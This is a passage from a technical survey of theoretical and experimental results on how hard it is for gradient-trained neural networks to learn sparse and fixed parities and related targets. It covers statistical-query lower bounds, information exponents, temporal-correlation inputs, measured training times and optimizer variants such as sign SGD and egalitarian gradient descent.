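A network with thousands of neurons and sparse initial weights can therefore learn from about 250 times fewer examples. For s sufficiently larger than k, Edelman and colleagues prove that a width of about (n/s)^k and a dataset of about n² · (s/k)^(k−1) examples are enough to identify the relevant coordinates with 99% probability, in a number of steps that does not grow with n. They also trained networks 50 times at each of many combinations of width and dataset size, and found that wider networks could succeed with less data. Greater width reduces the data needed only if the first layer learns. If the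 weights stay close to their initial values, a network of any width needs on the order of n^k examples to reach a low squared error.

### One fixed parity

The variance bound averages over many possible targets, and the bound of Edelman and colleagues only guarantees that some parity is hard. Neither rules out a method designed for one particular parity, since such a method could output the right function without any training. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues said that a parity known in advance is not difficult to learn. Their example was the *full parity*, the product of all n coordinates. A suitable LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time, can learn it.

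For ordinary networks with random initial weights, symmetry partly closes this gap. If the initial distribution is the same for every coordinate, renumbering the coordinates turns a run on one parity of degree k into an equally likely run on any other. Training therefore has the same chance of success on every parity of that degree, so an upper bound on the average chance also holds for each parity. Abbe and Sandon make this argument, and *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* applies it to parities.

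Shamir uses a similar symmetry for fixed targets that are small ReLU networks. He considers algorithms whose predictions stay the same after any invertible linear transformation of the inputs. If such an algorithm could efficiently learn one of these networks on every input distribution, it could learn nearly all such networks, which would contradict a conjecture that random logical formulas are hard to refute.

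The symmetry argument for parities works only if there are many sets of the same size. With n = 50, there are about ten billion sets of size 10 but only one of size 50, so for the full parity the variance bound is 1 and rules nothing out. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) say in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that, in practice, the full parity is no easier for gradient methods than parities of fewer coordinates. They credit Abbe and Boix-Adsera with raising the problem in 2022 and proving hardness for fixed parities whose degree is far from both 0 and n.

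Shoshani and Shamir solve this problem for two-layer ReLU networks by averaging over the weights and keeping the target fixed. A neuron's gradient signal depends on the Fourier coefficient at S of its on–off function, which is 1 when w·x is positive and 0 otherwise. If the weights are equal, this coefficient can be fairly large, with an absolute value of about 0.04 for the full parity of 101 coordinates. But if the weights are independent Gaussians, its average square is less than 6e^(−k/4), so its typical size at the same degree is at most about 0.000008.

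In the proof, the squared coefficient is written as an average over two independent inputs x and z. For Gaussian weights, the probability that a neuron is active on both inputs depends only on the angle between them, so it is a sum of powers of x·z. Multiplying this sum by χ_S(x)χ_S(z) and averaging removes every power below k, because a lower power cannot contain all k coordinates of S. The remaining terms are exponentially small in k.

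The training method in their theorem is gradient descent with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, starting from Gaussian weights of the same size. It minimises the correlation loss, which is minus the average of f(x) · χ_S(x). This is 0 for a network that outputs zero and −1 for one that outputs the parity exactly, which k + 1 neurons are enough to do. After T steps with step size η, the loss is within e^(−k/18) of zero, except with probability at most

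(η√T/(2σ) + T + 2) · e^(−k/18)

This holds when the degree k is large enough compared with the logarithms of the width, the input dimension, the noise and the number of steps. For example, if a network of 100 neurons is trained on the full parity of 1,000 coordinates for 1,000 steps, with σ = 0.01 and a step size of at most 1, the conditions require a degree of at least about 780. The full parity has degree 1,000, so the loss stays within 10⁻²⁴ of zero except with probability 2 × 10⁻²¹.

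The gradient is not small everywhere, so the proof also has to show that training is unlikely to reach the places where it is large. Shoshani and Shamir compare the real run with one that replaces every gradient of norm less than e^(−k/18) with zero. The noise makes the two runs almost indistinguishable. The modified run is a random walk until it reaches a place with a large gradient, and such places are so rare that it probably never reaches one.

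The result gives no information about parities of low degree. At k = 10, e^(−k/18) is 0.57, so the formula's bound on the failure probability is above 1. For sparse parities, the bounds based on C(n, k) are far more useful, and symmetry extends them to a fixed set S. Shoshani and Shamir also prove a version for the squared loss, but only for a single neuron. They leave open the squared loss for a full two-layer network, as well as SGD without added noise.

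| Source | Target | Noise or error | What the bound limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | random, from an uncorrelated set | none | variation of one gradient across targets |
| Shamir | random periodic function | any error up to ε | steps before the output can depend on the target |
| Abbe and Sandon | random, or fixed with symmetric initial weights | Gaussian | accuracy after training |
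| Edelman and colleagues | at least one parity of degree k | any error up to τ per entry | combinations of parameters, steps, batch size and success rate |
| Shoshani and Shamir | any fixed parity of high degree | Gaussian | correlation with the parity after training |

Every bound in this table that covers a whole training run relies on adversarial errors or added Gaussian noise, and Barzilai and Shamir point out that the noise from real minibatches is neither.

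## What the bounds assume, and when SGD escapes them

The error in a minibatch gradient comes from the examples themselves, unlike the adversarial or Gaussian errors in the lower bounds. It averages to zero, but it is larger in some directions than in others and changes as the weights move. It also contains information about the target, because every example has its correct label. A network designed to use this information can learn parities quickly.

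### Networks built to store examples

Abbe and Sandon construct such a network. Its initial weights take polynomial time to compute and do not depend on which parity is the target. Some weights serve as memory, and the gradient from each example changes them to record that example's bits. The rest of the network runs a fixed computation on the recorded bits. Its neurons stay on flat stretches of their activation function, where the gradient is zero, so training leaves their weights unchanged. If the computation is Gaussian elimination, the network learns parities. In the same way, SGD can imitate any algorithm that learns in polynomial time from polynomially many examples.

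SGD does not change the weights when the network already predicts the label correctly, so the memory would record a biased selection of examples. Abbe and Sandon correct for this by adding random bits to the inputs. The correction is unnecessary for parities because an algorithm can find S from examples that all have the same label.

The network, trained by SGD with one example per step, tolerates an error of up to 1/(n²T) in every weight at each of T steps. Noise of that size is enough to stop gradient descent on the full population gradient from learning parities of unrestricted degree. The methods differ because each SGD update preserves the details of its example, which the population gradient averages out.

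### Batch size and precision

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out how much averaging SGD can withstand. They limit each entry of an example's gradient to the range from −1 to 1, average over a batch of B examples, and round the result to a multiple of ε, the precision of the gradient. If

B · ε < 1/8

then SGD on a suitable network can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples. But if B · ε² exceeds a constant times the logarithm of the number of steps and parameters, then statistical queries with tolerance ε/8 can simulate any SGD run, and the lower bounds for parities apply.

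With 8 bits of precision, ε is 1/256, so batches of up to 31 examples satisfy the inequality. The equivalence with statistical queries begins at 65,536 examples times the constant and the logarithm, and Abbe and colleagues leave the range in between unresolved. With 24 bits, even batches of two million examples satisfy the inequality.

An algorithm can recover single examples from averages if the averages are precise enough. In a batch of B examples, the fraction with any yes-or-no property is a multiple of 1/B, so if the error is below 1/(2B), rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact number of examples with the property. The algorithm can count how many examples begin with a certain string of bits and lengthen the string, using a new batch each time, until only one example matches. It can then recover the rest of that example from other averages over the same batch.

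This procedure requires many averages over one batch, which is what a gradient contains. In Yang's version of the statistical query model, where every query uses a fresh sample, no such simulation of general learners is possible. To see how a gradient can supply the averages, let the labels be 0 or 1 and let the network output

f(x) = 1 − w₁q₁(x) − w₂q₂(x) − …

with all weights starting at 0. The network predicts 1 for every input, so only examples with label 0 contribute to the gradient of the squared loss. After one step of size 1, the weight wᵢ equals the batch average of qᵢ(x), with examples labelled 1 counted as zero.

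For n = 50, Gaussian elimination almost always finds the parity from 60 examples. By the formulas of Abbe and colleagues, SGD can extract 60 examples and run the elimination in about 612,000 steps, with at most 0.1 additional error. With one example per step, this takes far fewer examples than the roughly ten billion that the statistical-query count gives for parities of degree 10.

Full-batch gradient descent on a fixed training set of m examples has the same power if ε is below 1/(8m), even though it uses every example at every step. The proof that it becomes as weak as statistical queries requires m to exceed the number of steps times the number of parameters, divided by ε², up to logarithmic factors, but it is less clear exactly when this happens. Abbe and colleagues leave open whether full-batch gradient descent could simulate every learner at a fixed precision.

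They do not believe deep learning in practice works like their constructions, which need "an extremely particular initialization". Even mild restrictions may remove much of the constructions' power. They cite a 2021 result by Malach and others showing that requiring the network's output to be close to zero at the start can significantly change what gradient methods can learn.

Abbe and Sandon also prove that SGD with one example per step fails under other restrictions. It cannot learn parities of unrestricted degree in 2^(n/24) steps if each step may change far fewer than n/log n weights and each weight has only about log n bits. Their network, by contrast, changes about n weights to record an example with n coordinates. Another theorem allows SGD to change all the weights but adds Gaussian noise to the initial weights and to every update. If the first three derivatives of the loss stay bounded,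 the learning rate γ shrinks, and the number of steps grows as 1/γ, accuracy falls towards chance. The noise in each step scales as γ^1.5, so at small learning rates it is much smaller than the gradient step.

### When the adversary is too strong

Statistical-query bounds can also be too pessimistic for simple networks. Barzilai and Shamir give the example of a label that equals one unknown coordinate out of n. With a million coordinates, the chance that any wrong one matches all the labels in 40 random examples is about one in a million, because each does so with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. Barzilai and Shamir cite a 2020 proof by Amid and Warmuth that SGD on a sparsely connected two-layer network finds the right coordinate in about log n steps.

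They then consider queries that return a whole vector, as a gradient does, with an error of length at most τ. They prove that this problem takes at least τ²n/2 such queries, which is 5,000 for a million coordinates and τ = 0.1. The bound is so high because the adversary can put the entire error on the one coordinate that matters, whereas sampling noise spreads over all of them.

They find a similar discrepancy in recovering a hidden direction from noisy n × n matrices. An existing statistical-query bound suggests that this takes about n² examples, but gradient methods need only about n.

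### A lower bound for SGD without added noise

For these reasons, Barzilai and Shamir analyse SGD directly, with one fresh example per step and no added error. The network may have any architecture that first multiplies the input by a matrix W, which has one row of weights for each of the m first-layer neurons. The target depends on the input only through p fixed directions, where p is much smaller than n. Theorists call this a multi-index model, or a single-index model when p = 1.

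The proof tracks the *alignment* between the first-layer weights W and the relevant directions. For one neuron with weights w and one relevant direction u, the alignment is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between w and u. In general, it is the cosine of the smallest angle between the span of the rows of W and the span of the relevant directions. In n dimensions, a random vector's alignment with any fixed direction scales as 1/√n, so it is typically about 0.01 when n is 10,000.

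For a single neuron, every SGD step adds a multiple of the current input to the weights. If x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the input at step t and η is the learning rate, the weights after T steps are

w₀ − η · (a₁x⁽¹⁾ + a₂x⁽²⁾ + … + a_T x⁽ᵀ⁾)

where aₜ is the slope of the loss with respect to w·x⁽ᵗ⁾. If these slopes were constants and the inputs were Gaussian, the weights would follow a random walk with no preferred direction. The alignment would then stay near 1/√n however long training lasted. In real training, the slopes depend on the current label and on all earlier examples, so the weights can drift towards the relevant directions.

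The drift comes from the population gradient. If this gradient has length s, it moves the weights by at most about sT in T steps, ignoring the learning rate. The random part of the movement grows as √T in each direction, so the drift can exceed it only after about 1/s² steps. The proof is harder because s can grow as the alignment grows. Barzilai and Shamir bound s by an increasing function of the alignment and show that the alignment stays near its chance level until T reaches about 1/s², where s is now the value of the bound at chance level.

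This reasoning fails if a few rare examples cause most of the movement. To exclude that case, they define the *gradient condition number*

κ = G² / (smallest average squared slope)

where G is the largest possible length of the gradient with respect to Wx. The smallest average is taken over all steps up to T and all directions in the space of first-layer outputs. For a single neuron whose slope is always +1 or −1, κ is 1. If the slope is ±1 on one example in a thousand and 0 on the rest, κ is 1,000. The theorem keeps the alignment below about √(κmp/n), up to a constant and logarithmic factors, so it is useful only if κ does not grow quickly with n.

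The networks that imitate Gaussian elimination do not contradict the theorem, because some of their memory neurons have zero gradient at certain times, which makes κ infinite. Barzilai and Shamir leave open whether κ is large only in such artificial networks. They can bound it for two-layer networks that add up their neurons' outputs, use common activation functions such as ReLU, and are trained with the correlation loss.

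### The information exponent

To calculate how many examples the theorem requires, we need to know how quickly the population gradient shrinks as the alignment shrinks. For Gaussian inputs, this depends on the *information exponent*, the lowest degree k ≥ 1 at which the target correlates with a Hermite polynomial. Hermite polynomials play the same role for Gaussian inputs as parities do for uniform ±1 inputs, since every function with a finite average square is a weighted sum of them and different ones are uncorrelated.

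In one dimension, the first three nonconstant Hermite polynomials are proportional to z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The target z² has information exponent 2 because it is uncorrelated with z but correlated with z² − 1. The target z³ − 3z has exponent 3. Although it contains a term in z, its correlation with z is the average of z⁴ minus three times the average of z², which is 3 − 3 = 0. Barzilai and Shamir note that most functions have an exponent of at most 2, although z² · e^(−z²) has exponent 4.

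When the alignment is small, the population gradient is at most about the alignment to the power k − 1. At the chance level of 1/√n, this gives s ≈ n^(−(k−1)/2), so 1/s² is n^(k−1). For k = 1 the formula gives only a constant, and a separate argument shows that SGD needs about n examples. Together, the bounds say that SGD needs at least on the order of

n^max(k−1, 1)

examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and everything except the dimension. For n = 1,000, this is about a thousand examples at exponents 1 and 2, a million at exponent 3 and a billion at exponent 4. Until then, the loss stays close to its initial value.

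Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath found the same dependence on k in 2021, but for a version of SGD that keeps the weight vector on a sphere and uses a learning rate of at most about n^(−max(k/2, 1)). Barzilai and Shamir allow ordinary SGD with a learning rate of up to about 1/√n. For two-layer networks and single-index targets, their result also allows the width to be polynomial in n. For deeper networks, n must be much larger than the square of the width, and the theorem assumes a bound on κ without proving it.

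A product of k factors such as tanh(uᵢ·x), with perpendicular vectors uᵢ of fixed length, has information exponent k. It is a smooth counterpart of a parity, and the theorem implies that SGD needs about n^(k−1) examples to learn it. Kou and colleagues achieve the same power of n for Boolean parities with sign SGD. However, Barzilai and Shamir do not prove a lower bound for Boolean parities. Their general theorem permits uniform ±1 inputs, but applying it would require a bound on the size of the population gradient at each alignment, which they prove only for Gaussian inputs and the correlation loss.

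### Periodic targets

For periodic targets, Barzilai and Shamir prove that training takes longer than any polynomial in n. The target is sin(u·x), with a vector u of length √n. Its information exponent is only 1, but the function oscillates so rapidly that the population gradient is exponentially small unless the weights are already well aligned with u. For a neuron with alignment r, the gradient is at most

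(1 + √n) · e^(−n(1−r²)/2)

in length, up to a constant. At n = 100 and r = 0.1, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹.

One lower bound applies to two-layer networks with Gaussian initial weights and a learning rate of at most 1/n. For sufficiently large n, the loss stays exponentially close to its initial value for e^(n^(1/3)) steps, with high probability if the width is polynomial in n. This holds even if every neuron computes a sine and so has exactly the same form as the target. Unlike earlier bounds for periodic functions, including Shamir's, this one does not require errors in the gradient.

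The number of steps is about 22,000 for n = 1,000 but about 3 × 10⁴³ for n = 1,000,000. Barzilai and Shamir say that any power below 1/2 could replace 1/3, so the number could grow even faster with n. The theorem applies only when n is large enough, but it gives no threshold.

All these results assume batches of one example. Barzilai and Shamir expect that larger batches would reduce the required number of steps but not the number of examples, and they leave out the proof.

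### Reusing examples and changing the loss

The information exponent describes learners that use only correlations with the label. SGD on fresh examples with the squared loss or the correlation loss is such a learner, because the gradient depends on the label y only through y times a function of the input. If labels are real numbers, another function of y can be more informative. For example, y = z³ − 3z has information exponent 3, but y² correlates with a polynomial of degree 2, since the average of y²(z² − 1) is 36. An exponent of 2 instead of 3 corresponds to needing about n examples instead of n².

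In 2024, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues defined the *generative exponent* as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. Barzilai and Shamir consider it a better measure of difficulty for training methods that are not limited to correlations.

Changing the loss is one way to transform the label. The absolute error |f(x) − y| has a slope of +1 when the output is above the label and −1 when it is below, so the slope is not a linear function of y. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro showed in 2024 that the choice of loss can therefore change how many gradient queries a learner needs to find the relevant coordinates of a sparse function.

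Using a batch twice has a similar effect. Suppose a neuron with a smooth activation function σ trains on an example with the correlation loss. The first step changes w·x by η · y · σ′(w·x) · |x|², where σ′ is the slope of σ. If the neuron then sees the same example again, its gradient is proportional to

y · σ′( w·x + η · y · σ′(w·x) · |x|² )

When SGD reuses an example, the label appears inside σ′ as well as outside it, so the gradient contains terms in y² and higher powers. With a fresh example, the earlier update would depend on a different label, and these powers would not appear.

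Neither change helps with parities, because with labels of ±1 every statistical query already reduces to a correlation.

### Inputs that are not uniform or independent

Parities become easier to learn when the inputs are not uniform. Suppose the coordinates are independent and each equals +1 with probability 3/4, and so has mean 1/2. A parity of degree 5 then has a correlation of (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, with each relevant coordinate, because multiplying the parity by that coordinate leaves a product of four. Multiplying by an irrelevant coordinate gives a product of six, so that correlation is (1/2)⁶, or 1/64. The difference between the two correlations does not shrink as n grows. A cue also makes the inputs non-uniform, but the core coordinates, considered alone, remain uniform.

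*The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2026) keeps the inputs uniform but makes successive examples depend on each other. The inputs follow a random walk from a random starting point. Each step flips the sign of one randomly chosen coordinate with probability q and otherwise leaves the input unchanged. A parity label changes only when the flipped coordinate belongs to S, so a learner can find S by noting which flips change the label. For n = 50, k = 5 and q = 0.9, it takes 127 steps on average for every relevant coordinate to flip at least once.

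Cornacchia and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network can use the same information without a special procedure for recording flips. They train it with a *temporal-difference loss*, which compares the change in the network's output between two successive examples with the change in the label. Let Δy be the change in the label and Δxⱼ the change in coordinate j. For a parity of degree 2 or more, the product Δy · Δxⱼ averages to zero for every coordinate, so correlations still don't reveal S. But the square of this product is 16 when coordinate j is relevant and flips, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 16q/n for relevant coordinates and zero for irrelevant ones.

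Training has two stages. All first-layer weights start at zero, and one large step with the temporal-difference loss moves the weights on relevant coordinates by random amounts while leaving the others near zero. The algorithm then freezes the first layer, draws new biases, and trains the second layer with the ordinary squared loss. The proof must show that the first stage is unlikely to produce one of the few weight combinations from which the second layer cannot represent the target.

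For fixed k and a fixed accuracy, the total number of examples is proportional to n, up to logarithmic factors. The method works for any function of k coordinates if each coordinate has enough influence on the label. However, the constants grow exponentially with k, and the length of the second stage contains a factor of 1/ε¹⁸, where the probability of failure is proportional to ε.

The same paper extends Abbe and Sandon's bound for noisy gradient descent to random-walk inputs. It covers fully connected networks with random initial weights and any convex loss that evaluates one example at a time, such as the squared or hinge loss. For a network with M parameters, gradient entries limited to ±A, noise of standard deviation σ, and batches of B consecutive examples, the accuracy after T steps is at most

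1/2 + (T · √M · A / 2σ) · (CP + n/(qB))^(1/4)

where CP is the cross-predictability, as in the original bound. The term n/(qB) is what remains of the dependence between examples after averaging over the batch. In a very large batch, this dependence has almost no effect, and learning is about as hard as with independent examples.

This lower bound applies only to very large batches. For a network with about n parameters and constant A/σ, it rules out training in a number of steps proportional to n only if k is greater than 6 and the batch has more than n⁷ examples. For n = 50, n⁷ is almost 800 billion.

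Experiments with small batches give different results. Cornacchia and colleagues trained a four-layer network on a parity of degree 5 with n = 50, using one example per step and five random seeds. On random-walk inputs, the network reached high test accuracy with the temporal-difference loss and also succeeded with the ordinary squared loss, which did better in some runs. No theorem yet explains this result for the squared loss. On independent inputs, the network learned nothing significant from the same number of examples with either loss.

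### Which assumptions hold in ordinary training

In practice, training starts from random weights. They lack the memory and elimination procedure of the artificial networks, and they support the symmetry argument that one fixed parity is as hard to learn as a random one. Numerical precision, by contrast, does not make ordinary SGD equivalent to a statistical-query method. With 24 bits and a batch of 1,000, B · ε is far below 1/8, while at 8 bits the same batch falls in the range that Abbe and colleagues leave unresolved.

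Most training also makes several passes over a fixed dataset, whereas Barzilai and Shamir assume a fresh example at every step. Classifiers usually minimise the logistic loss. Barzilai and Shamir's general theorem allows this loss if the gradients with respect to the first layer's outputs stay bounded, but all their explicit sample counts use the correlation loss. Shuffling a dataset removes most of the dependence between successive examples, but it does not make the pixels of an image independent or uniform.

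Experiments on sparse parities come closer to the theory's assumptions because they can use uniform inputs, fresh examples and random initial weights. But none of these lower bounds strictly applies to experiments that use SGD with moderate batches, ordinary precision and no added noise, so how closely their training times follow n^k has to be measured.

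## Learning times on parities without a cue

The lower bounds give the minimum work gradient methods need, but they don't show that ordinary networks succeed with that amount. In 2022, Barak and colleagues trained many standard networks on sparse parities and found that the networks learn them when n and k are small. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. The researchers also worked out where the training signal comes from.

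### The signal in the first gradient

A ReLU neuron with an odd number n of inputs, all weights equal to 1 and no bias is active exactly when most coordinates are +1. Its on–off function is therefore (1 + Maj(x))/2, where Maj(x) is the majority vote. For a parity label, the entries of the population gradient are, up to sign, Fourier coefficients of this function, so they are half the corresponding coefficients of the majority function.

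These coefficients have an exact formula. For a set of m coordinates, the coefficient is zero if m is even. If m is odd, its absolute value is

C((n−1)/2, (m−1)/2) / C(n−1, m−1) × C(n−1, (n−1)/2) / 2^(n−1)

and its sign is positive for m = 1, 5, 9 and so on, and negative for m = 3, 7, 11 and so on. The last factor is the probability that the other n − 1 coordinates split evenly, so that a single coordinate decides the vote. For n = 5, the formula gives 3/8 at m = 1 and −1/8 at m = 3. Half of these values are the 3/16 and 1/16 in the earlier example with five coordinates.

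For fixed m, the coefficient shrinks as n^(−m/2). For a parity of even degree k, m is k − 1 for a relevant coordinate and k + 1 for an irrelevant one. The relevant entries therefore have a size of order n^(−(k−1)/2), and they are (n − k)/(k − 1) times larger than the irrelevant ones. The difference in size is the *Fourier gap*. For n = 51, the formula gives these values:

| Degree k | Gradient on a relevant weight | Gradient on an irrelevant weight | Examples needed to detect the gap |
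|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | about 330 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | about 870,000 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | about 240 million |
| 10 | 0.0000013 | 0.0000003 | about 940 billion |

A learner can find S by averaging the gradient over a large batch and picking the k entries with the largest absolute values. This works once the sampling error is well below the gap, which takes about n^(k−1) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling n multiplies that number by about 8 when k = 4 and by about 32 when k = 6.

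The method fails for odd k, because the sets then have even sizes and all their coefficients are zero. A bias breaks the symmetry that makes them zero, and some networks that Barak and colleagues tested could not learn parities of odd degree without one. Choosing the initial weights at random from +1 and −1 changes only the signs of the coefficients. There is no such formula for uniform or Gaussian weights, so Barak and colleagues calculated the gradients numerically over all 2¹⁵ inputs for n = 15. A non-negligible share of random neurons had a Fourier gap comparable to the majority function's.

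### Training a whole network

The gradient of a single ReLU neuron can reveal S, but the neuron cannot output the parity. For even k, Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained by SGD on the hinge loss can learn the parity with a width of order 2^k, ignoring smaller factors, and batches of about n^k examples. The hinge loss is zero when f(x) has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to how far f(x) falls short of this.

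In the proof, the first step uses enough weight decay (shrinking all weights towards zero) to erase the initial first-layer weights, leaving only a multiple of the gradient. If a neuron's initial weights on the k relevant coordinates all had the same sign, its new weights on those coordinates are nearly equal and its other weights are much smaller, so its output depends almost entirely on how many relevant coordinates are +1. The signs all match with probability 2^(1−k), so the width has to grow exponentially with k. The first layer then stays fixed, and SGD only has to learn how to combine neurons with different biases, which is a convex problem and so has no bad local minima.

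In the theorem, the batch is large enough for the relevant coordinates to emerge after one step. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary training, which accumulates the signal over many small batches while the weights keep changing. Barak and colleagues prove a result for every batch size only for a special architecture, the *disjoint PolyNet*, which divides the coordinates into k equal blocks, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the k sums. If each block contains one relevant coordinate, SGD with a suitable learning-rate schedule needs at most about (n/k)^(2k−1) steps. The exponent in this upper bound is roughly twice the one in the lower bound.

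### Measured training times

The main experiments used 15 configurations, including two-layer networks of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons with ReLU or z^k activations, single neurons with oscillating activations such as a sine, and PolyNets without separate blocks. The experiments covered every combination of n = 10, 20 or 30 with k = 2, 3 or 4, and batch sizes in powers of two from 1 to 1,024. They also varied the initial distribution and the loss function. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led at least 5 of 25 runs to 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps.

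Two-layer networks with only k neurons, the minimum needed to represent the parity, were less reliable and required batches of at least 16. Transformers had the same limitations and also needed the Adam optimizer, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight.

For selected architectures, Barak and colleagues measured the median training time over 1,000 runs, with n from 10 to 40 and k from 2 to 8. At small n, the number of steps followed a power law n^(αk), where α depended on the architecture. The networks and their initial weights had no built-in bias towards functions of few coordinates, yet the training time depended on k. A random search over weights or over all subsets would have taken time exponential in n.

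With a constant learning rate, the exponent of the power law increased at larger n. Barak and colleagues suspect this is because each step moves the weights, which changes the population gradient before the network has trained on enough examples to identify the relevant coordinates. But moving the weights can also help. The Fourier gap of a single sine neuron grew as they trained it.

These experiments used fresh examples with correct labels, so in principle a network could have imitated Gaussian elimination. A test of this possibility, with n = 50 and k = 3, used data with some labels flipped at random. A network of 100 ReLU neurons still learned the parity with 49% of the labels wrong, although training took much longer. Gaussian elimination would fail at that noise level. For a gradient method, the noise only reduces the signal to 2% of its former size, so by the 1/s² rule it needs about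 2,500 times as many examples.

Deeper networks can learn a parity even when the correlation between the label and a single first-layer neuron's output has zero gradient. With the activation function z², this gradient is zero for any parity of degree above 2. Three-layer networks with this activation still learned parities of degree up to 4, with n up to 30, within 20,000 steps in all ten runs. Training the layers together lets them learn parities they could not learn one at a time, because the later layers add higher powers of the input to the first layer's gradient.

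### Why the loss hides the progress

In nearly all of these experiments, the loss and accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then improved suddenly. The disjoint PolyNet makes it possible to calculate why. Suppose all its weights start at 1, and it follows the population gradient of the correlation loss in very small steps. The gradient on a relevant weight is minus the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, and the gradient on every irrelevant weight is zero. All relevant weights then have the same value v, which grows at the rate

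dv/dt = v^(k−1)

For k ≥ 3, v grows slowly at first, then ever faster, and becomes infinite in a finite time. When v reaches a given value, the fraction of that time remaining is 1/v^(k−2).

The accuracy also depends on v, but it hardly changes while v is small. Each block adds v times its relevant coordinate to the sum of its irrelevant ones, so the irrelevant coordinates often determine the sign. The network's correlation with the label is the product of the correlations of all k blocks, which is tiny when each is small. For n = 100 and k = 4, each block has 24 irrelevant coordinates, and the values are as follows:

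| Relevant weight v | Share of the time elapsed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50.03% |
| 2 | 75% | 50.5% |
| 4 | 94% | 55.5% |
| 8 | 98.4% | 82% |
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.8% |

The relevant weights double during the first three quarters of training, while accuracy rises by less than half a percentage point. Barak and colleagues prove that, as the blocks get larger, the share of training time spent with an error of at least 49% approaches 100%.

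Ordinary networks showed similar hidden progress. The drift from the population gradient eventually outgrows the random part of SGD's movement, so the largest change in any weight since the start of training can reveal this progress. Even while the loss was flat, this change was clearly different from what random noise alone would produce. The loss fell only once the relevant weights had outgrown all the others.

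In networks with 1,000 neurons and the activation z^k, the error declined steadily from the start, without a plateau. It declined faster with larger batches and greater width. ReLU networks had plateaus at every batch size.

### Fixed datasets and wider networks

When a network trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset, the number of examples and the number of steps can vary separately. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer networks this way about 200,000 times, with widths from 10 to 100,000 and datasets of 100 to one million examples. Wide enough networks needed far fewer than n^k examples. Wider networks also succeeded more often and in fewer steps.

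Sparse initial weights had similar benefits. In smaller experiments, giving each neuron just two nonzero weights worked best. The proof described earlier requires more nonzero weights than this. For initializations with fewer than k nonzero weights, Edelman and colleagues prove only that one step of gradient descent produces a part of the network that approximately computes the parity. A neuron that happens to start with s of the k relevant coordinates only has to learn the other k − s, and its signal is correspondingly larger.

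With barely enough data, the networks first fitted their training examples and only much later became accurate on new ones, a delay known as *grokking*. In this regime, smaller datasets required many more steps. In some narrower networks, more data made training slower and less likely to succeed, but this effect disappeared as width increased. None of the lower bounds predicts that more data could be harmful.

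Width brings smaller benefits when every example is fresh. Barak and colleagues varied it from one neuron to three million for k = 3 and n = 30, 40 or 50, with batches of 128. Training times stopped improving at large widths. If each neuron were an independent random guess at S, a network with ten times as many neurons would finish about ten times sooner.

### Upper bounds that match

Glasgow proved in 2023 that SGD can learn parities of degree 2 with close to the minimum number of examples. According to the comparison by Kou and colleagues, her theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network trained on the logistic loss. The width and the number of steps are powers of log n, and the total number of examples is n times a power of log n. Batches therefore average about n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier proofs for networks of polynomial width required about n² examples. However, Glasgow's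 theorem guarantees an error of at most ε only when n is exponentially large in a power of 1/ε.

Kou and colleagues achieve the matching exponent for every fixed degree with sign SGD. Their network has about 2^k neurons with the activation z^k, and its second-layer weights stay at +1 or −1. With the correlation loss, the gradient on coordinate i is proportional to the average of

y · xᵢ · (w·x)^(k−1)

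If i is relevant, y · xᵢ is the product of the other k − 1 relevant coordinates, which also appears in the expansion of (w·x)^(k−1), so the average is not zero. If i is irrelevant, y · xᵢ is a product of k + 1 coordinates, and the expansion contains no product of that many, so the average is exactly zero. But the values for single examples vary by about n^((k−1)/2), so distinguishing the two cases takes about n^(k−1) examples, as with the majority function.

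The rest of the method removes this noise. The gradients on irrelevant weights are too small for sign SGD to act on, so weight decay shrinks these weights by a constant factor at each step. The relevant weights all move by the same amount, whereas ordinary SGD would move some neurons much faster than others, because with this activation the size of the gradient depends on a product of weights. With batches of about n^(k−1) examples, sign SGD needs about k log n steps.

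The following table ignores logarithmic factors and treats k and the target accuracy as fixed. In the third row, s is the number of nonzero initial weights per neuron.

| Result | Degree | Width | Batch | Steps | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | even | constant | n^k | n | n^(k+1) |
| Glasgow | 2 | constant | n | constant | n |
| Edelman and colleagues | even | (n/s)^k | whole dataset | constant | n² · s^(k−1) |
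| Kou and colleagues | any | constant | n^(k−1) | constant | n^(k−1) |

In a network of constant width, each example counts as about n queries, so the statistical-query bound corresponds to about n^(k−1) examples. Sign SGD matches this number for every fixed k, and Glasgow's result matches it for k = 2. The higher exponent in the first row comes from an upper bound, so ordinary SGD may need fewer examples.

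### Changing the optimizer

More recent work has shortened parity training by changing how the optimizer uses the gradient. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) observe in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* that gradient descent moves much faster in some directions than in others. The gradient of the first layer is a matrix with one row per neuron. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Their method, egalitarian gradient descent (EGD), keeps the directions but sets every nonzero singular value to 1, so that weak directions progress as fast as strong ones. Muon, an optimizer that developers also use to train large language models, performs a similar operation.

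The networks had two layers and 50 or 100 ReLU neurons, and were trained on the hinge loss with weight decay and batches of 32. The table gives the number of epochs (passes over the training data) and the computing time needed to reach 95% accuracy.

| n and k | Epochs, SGD | Epochs, EGD | Seconds, SGD | Seconds, EGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 2 | 7,873 | 109 | 409 | 28 |
| 100 and 3 | 1,784 | 115 | 89 | 36 |
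| 50 and 4 | 5,273 | 254 | 253 | 51 |

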